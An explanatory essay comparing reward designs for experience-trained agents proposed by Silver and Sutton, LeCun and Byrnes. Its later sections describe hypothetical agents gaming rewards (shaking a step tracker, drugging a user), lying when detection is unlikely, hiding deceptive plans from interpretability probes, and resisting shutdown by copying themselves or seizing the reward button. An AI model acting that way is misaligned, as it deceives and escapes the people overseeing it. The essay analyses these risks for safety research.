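Some researchers expect future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, not from human writing, which would make the choice of reward much more important. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose drawing rewards from measurements of the world. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a fixed set of basic drives. Steven Byrnes thinks that neither design would produce a safe agent, and that researchers should study how human social drives work and try to build something similar.

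| Design | What triggers reward | Who makes the intermediate goals | Can the reward function change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | Measurements that fit the user's goal, such as heart rate or exam results | The agent | Yes, through the user's feedback |
| LeCun | Built-in drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity | The agent, through planning | The drives are fixed, but their weights can change |
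| Byrnes | Built-in drives, some of which respond to the agent's thoughts | The agent | Yes, because learning changes which thoughts trigger it |

All three leave the intermediate goals to the agent, so they disagree mainly about what should trigger reward.

### Heart rates and exam results

Silver and Sutton criticize a common way of training language models, in which an expert rates a model's advice before anyone has followed it. If the expert doesn't recognize a good new idea, the model gets no reward for it and can't become much better than the expert. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. For a cake recipe, the reward could be a report from someone who has eaten the cake.

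The world has many such signals, including profit, error rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. A general assistant can't pursue just one of them, because its users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and produces a single reward. If someone wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If they want to learn Spanish, it might depend on their exam results. Users also say how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

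Suppose the network starts by giving 1 for every thousand steps and 0.5 for every hour of sleep. The agent considers two daily plans:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 20,000 | 5 hours | 22.5 | 40 |
| Moderate training | 10,000 | 8 hours | 14 | 42 |

The agent recommends hard training, and the user complains of exhaustion. The network then raises the reward for an hour of sleep to 4, which makes moderate training the better plan.

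This design combines top-level and primitive reward. The user's satisfaction is the final outcome, and the agent learns from simpler signals that should lead to it. The grid-world experiments had the same two levels, with fitness in place of satisfaction. But the researchers could try thousands of reward functions on simulated creatures, while an assistant has to find a good reward function during its user's life.

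Silver and Sutton think feedback could also prevent disasters. If an agent made too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise each other's targets when someone games them. They acknowledge that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

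Silver has since left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. It raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. One of the six new "cofounders", Junhyuk Oh, will lead its work on reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia, which invested in the company, describe a "superlearner" that will discover everything from basic movements to scientific breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pretraining or imitation. This goes further than the 2025 proposal, which allowed for language models in an agent's planning. Sutton is pursuing his own design, OaK, at a separate company.

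### Fixed drives and a trained critic

LeCun described his design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He uses costs instead of rewards, so the agent tries to keep the number low. The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which comes from built-in drives that learning can't change. Pain and hunger raise it. LeCun suggests that a full battery, a new situation, contact with people or the sight of joy in someone nearby could lower it. TC is the *trainable critic*, which predicts future intrinsic costs. It learns from a memory of past states by reducing the error

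(IC(s_{t+d}) − TC(s_t))²

where s_t is an old state and s_{t+d} is the state d steps later. The critic does roughly the same job as a value function.

The agent chooses what to do by using a learned model of the world to predict where a series of actions would lead. It adds up the costs along the way and changes the actions to lower the total. Suppose a cleaning robot plans three steps ahead and, for simplicity, uses the critic only for the last one. If it keeps cleaning, its drives add no cost during those steps, but it ends up far from the charger with a low battery, so the critic predicts a later cost of 8. Returning to the charger adds a cost of 1 per step, because the robot sees nothing new, but the critic predicts no later cost. The totals are 8 and 3, so reaching the charger becomes an intermediate goal, and the robot heads there before its battery is low.

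For longer tasks, another module, the *configurator*, would set subgoals and adjust the weight of each drive. LeCun left open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

Fixed drives prevent an agent from gradually unlearning its concern for people. But if the designer has chosen a drive badly, user feedback can't correct it, whereas in Silver and Sutton's design it could. The adjustable weights also weaken the protection, because a configurator could turn empathy down to almost zero, leaving the drive intact but with little influence.

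A drive also has to respond to something the agent can detect, such as joy in nearby faces. An agent rewarded by such joy might help people, but it might also pressure them to smile or avoid anyone who is sad. Evolution had many generations to remove the worst drives of this kind, yet the simulated creatures in Kanagawa and Doya's experiment still often evolved a taste for poison.

### Lying and getting caught

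Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful agents will learn mainly from experience, but he thinks their reward system would make such agents indifferent to whether people live or die. His first objection is that every signal on their list has loopholes. The Spanish assistant could threaten the examiner, and the fitness assistant could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker registered 100,000 steps and the user slept for 8 hours, the adjusted reward in the example above would be 132, more than three times the reward for either honest plan.

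The user could complain about the paint shaker, and the network could lower the reward for steps. In Byrnes's view, the agent would then just find another loophole, such as drugging the user to increase their hours of sleep. He compares the possible combinations of signals to a snake pit. Choosing cleverly among them doesn't help if a sufficiently capable agent would do something terrible with any of them.

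Byrnes's second objection applies to a much larger class of rewards, including most of those in earlier sections. *Reward Function Design* calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behavior and the state of the world. Such a reward can punish an agent for getting caught lying but not for lying itself, because an undetected lie looks the same as the truth.

Suppose a lie adds 1 to an agent's reward and getting caught subtracts 10. If people catch half of all lies, a lie earns an average of 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent does better by being honest. If they catch only 5%, a lie earns an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that maximizes this reward will lie whenever its chance of getting caught is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to 1% but doesn't remove it.

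An agent trained this way could still come to dislike lying itself. As long as people catch every lie, "don't lie" and "don't get caught" lead to the same behavior, as "go to the coin" and "go right" do in CoinRun. Once some lies go undetected, each one that earns reward strengthens the second rule and weakens the first. The argument is therefore stronger for an agent that keeps learning after it has become good at deception than for one that learned honesty early and then stopped learning from reward.

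People don't usually learn to hurt others whenever they can get away with it. Byrnes illustrates this with an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers him a series of secret deals. The first would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, and Byrnes would accept. A later one would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a bubble tea for his wife. He would refuse, even though nobody would find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering would be unpleasant in itself. An agent with a behaviorist reward would not find that thought unpleasant.

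### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes concludes that some rewards should depend on what the agent is thinking. Human compassion and pride seem to work this way, perhaps through predictors that, he proposes, connect learned concepts to inborn reactions. Curiosity is a simpler example, since its reward depends on what the agent already knows. Such rewards aren't automatically safe. For example, the curious agent in Montezuma's Revenge kept jumping over a skull.

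Thoughts allow an agent to care about how it gets a result as well as about the result itself. *Reward Function Design* describes an imaginary paperclip maker that judges each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both. The second idea can't be replaced with a goal for the future, such as "the humans will end up in control", because the agent could satisfy that by taking control now and giving it back later.

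Byrnes thinks pride gives people desires of this second kind. Someone who is proud of being honest feels good about telling the truth now, whatever the consequences. A desire to impress a friend tomorrow is different, because a lie might satisfy it just as well.

Unlike evolution, an engineer building such a system can inspect a trained network to see where it represents a concept. The kind of probe that detected a representation of king safety in AlphaZero could in principle detect an intention to deceive, and the agent could get a negative reward each time it did. In the earlier example, a lie would then earn 1 − 10 = −9 whether or not people caught it.

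But the probe would have to recognize the thought reliably, and training would reward the agent for any form of deception that the probe missed. The agent might learn honesty, or it might learn to hide deceptive plans from the probe by representing them differently. Byrnes's account of compassion suggests updating the probe only when there is direct evidence to learn from, as a partial defense. This would keep the probe from losing what it had learned, but it wouldn't stop the agent from finding forms of deception that the probe misses.

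Human social drives are also an imperfect model. In Byrnes's account, the same circuit makes a friend's happiness and an enemy's suffering rewarding. A designer would want to copy only the first effect, but nobody yet knows whether that is possible. Byrnes says he has been making gradual progress, but that neither he nor anyone else has a good plan. His proposal is a research program, whereas the other two at least specify where the reward would come from.

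### The person who avoids an addictive drug

Even a good reward function doesn't determine what an agent will want, because the agent's desires may match the reward closely or loosely. Byrnes gives the example of addictive drugs, which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted. A drug would give them a strong reward, but they act on their learned estimate of its value, which is negative.

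Suppose someone's estimate is −5, based on what they have heard about addiction, and the drug would give an immediate reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later consequences, trying it once would change the estimate to

−5 + 0.5 × (10 − (−5)) = 2.5

The person would now want the drug. As long as they never try it, no prediction error occurs, so the estimate stays at −5 and the gap between the reward and the desire can last a lifetime.

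If an agent's desires fit its reward too closely, it will exploit any error in the reward, with wireheading as the extreme case. An assistant rewarded for positive feedback might threaten its user to get it. This suggests stopping the process before the fit gets too close, as the person does by never trying the drug.

But when an agent's desires fit its rewards only loosely, they depend on accidents of training. Two people with the same inborn rewards may want very different things if one of them tried the drug at sixteen. The CoinRun agent's desire to go right also fit its rewards loosely, and it came from where the coins happened to be. *Reward Function Design* considers it too crude to stop all changes to an agent's desires at a fixed time. Pausing only some changes in some situations seems more promising, but the designer would still have to know which desires were worth keeping.

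A loosely fitting agent may also resist correction. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. They change their own future rewards to protect what they want now. This is good for them, but an artificial agent that did the same would be a problem for a designer who planned to fix its goals with later rewards.

A reader's comment on *Reward Function Design* suggests that errors would be less dangerous if an agent treated reward as uncertain evidence of what is valuable. The agent would then have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later learn that it had been wrong. De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism describes such an agent. The agent would still need a way to tell good evidence from bad, and it might lose its caution once it became confident.

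### What happens under heavy optimization

One objection to Byrnes's proposal applies to all three designs. In each, the agent tries to maximize or minimize a number, and a very capable agent may find extreme ways to do so, however carefully the number is designed. One reader of Byrnes's critique argues that fixes for reward hacking can work across the range of cases developers test but fail in more extreme ones.

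How serious this is depends on what kind of errors the reward contains. Suppose each plan's score is its real quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Of 1,000 plans, the one with the highest score will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and its error will also average about 2.3 standard deviations. The score exaggerates how good the plan is, but choosing by score still helps. Now suppose one plan tampers with the sensor, which adds an error of 50 standard deviations to its score. That plan will score highest whatever its real quality. The more plans an agent can consider, the more likely it is to find one like this.

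Desires about how to act, such as keeping people in control, could rule out some of these plans. Whether they do depends on how the agent combines its scores for control and for paperclips. If it adds them and the paperclip score has no upper limit, enough paperclips will outweigh any loss of control. A strict minimum for control would prevent this trade, but the agent could then search for plans that merely seem to leave people in control. Thought-based rewards don't escape the objection, although they might give the agent less reason to look for loopholes.

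### Can feedback come in time?

Silver's response to the worry about extremes relies on feedback. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, he imagined a system whose overall goal is human well-being. As soon as making paperclips began to distress people, the system would change the combination of signals it was pursuing. Silver added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

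Byrnes accepts that feedback works well today. If developers don't like what a trained agent does, they switch it off and change the reward. The OpenAI boat that drove in circles was easy to correct this way. But he expects a sufficiently capable agent to plan for the possibility that people will switch it off, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. The agent might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer, and feedback would then come too late or be under the agent's control.

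A reader objected that reward hacking might hold back capabilities too. If an AI that does research is rewarded for papers that look good, it may write convincing papers whose ideas don't work. Companies would then have to solve much of the reward hacking problem before they could build anything extremely capable. Byrnes replied that companies could wait before giving the reward. For example, a company could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, and staff would press the reward button only after checking the bank account. This top-level reward would be very sparse, but Byrnes expects powerful agents to be able to learn from sparse rewards.

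The button would produce useful work until the agent was able to seize it. It would be much less useful for safety research, where people have no objective measure, such as a bank balance, to check whether an argument is right. The agent would learn to write arguments that convince people, and experts on AI safety have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct.

Feedback will therefore come in time only if people can detect bad motives before agents can hide them. Recent evidence is mixed. The model Anthropic deliberately trained to seek reward behaved well in tests without a clear grader, so feedback from those tests alone would have missed the problem. But the researchers found it in other tests, and the model had not escaped human control. Silver and Sutton point out that real-world experiments take time, which could also help. No agent can complete the trials for a new drug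 overnight, for example. But this delay offers little protection in areas such as programming, where an agent can learn from thousands of attempts an hour.

### Starting with human concepts

The three designs may rely too much on reward. A pretrained language model already has concepts such as honesty and consent, and it tends to behave like the people whose writing it learned from. Its developers only need to strengthen some of these tendencies, as Anthropic tried to do by training Claude on explanations of good behavior.

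Byrnes agrees that this makes today's language models different. When a model learns that the next letter in a text is "a", it also learns to write "a" in that situation, so it copies what people do without having to want to. The agents he worries about would learn only facts from watching people. If such an agent saw a man waiting in line for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream, but it would want to wait its turn only if waiting served something it already wanted. Byrnes therefore takes a language model's kindness as real, though limited, evidence that it isn't secretly hostile.

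He expects this protection to weaken as reinforcement learning contributes more to what models can do. In April 2025 he thought that their abilities still came overwhelmingly from pretraining. DeepSeek's experiment was already some evidence against this, since reinforcement learning had greatly improved R1-Zero's math. Anthropic found that a model rewarded for cheating went on to misbehave in other ways, which supports the concern about behavior. But the remedy was to tell the model that cheating was allowed, and this could work only because the model understood the instruction.

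In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes also argues that future agents will be harder to control because reward functions are written in code, not natural language. That contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the code can use a language model to judge whether an action was honest. MONA's judge works in a similar way. In his critique of Silver and Sutton, Byrnes replies that a learned judge inside the reward changes how an agent will exploit the reward but doesn't prevent exploitation. DeepSeek's trouble with its reward model for helpfulness supports him.

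A designer still benefits if an agent has human concepts before its first reward. An agent with a rough idea of honesty, for example, can learn from a correction that an agent with no exposure to text would not understand. Ineffable Intelligence plans to do without pretraining and imitation, so it would give up this advantage, and its agents would depend much more on a well-designed reward.
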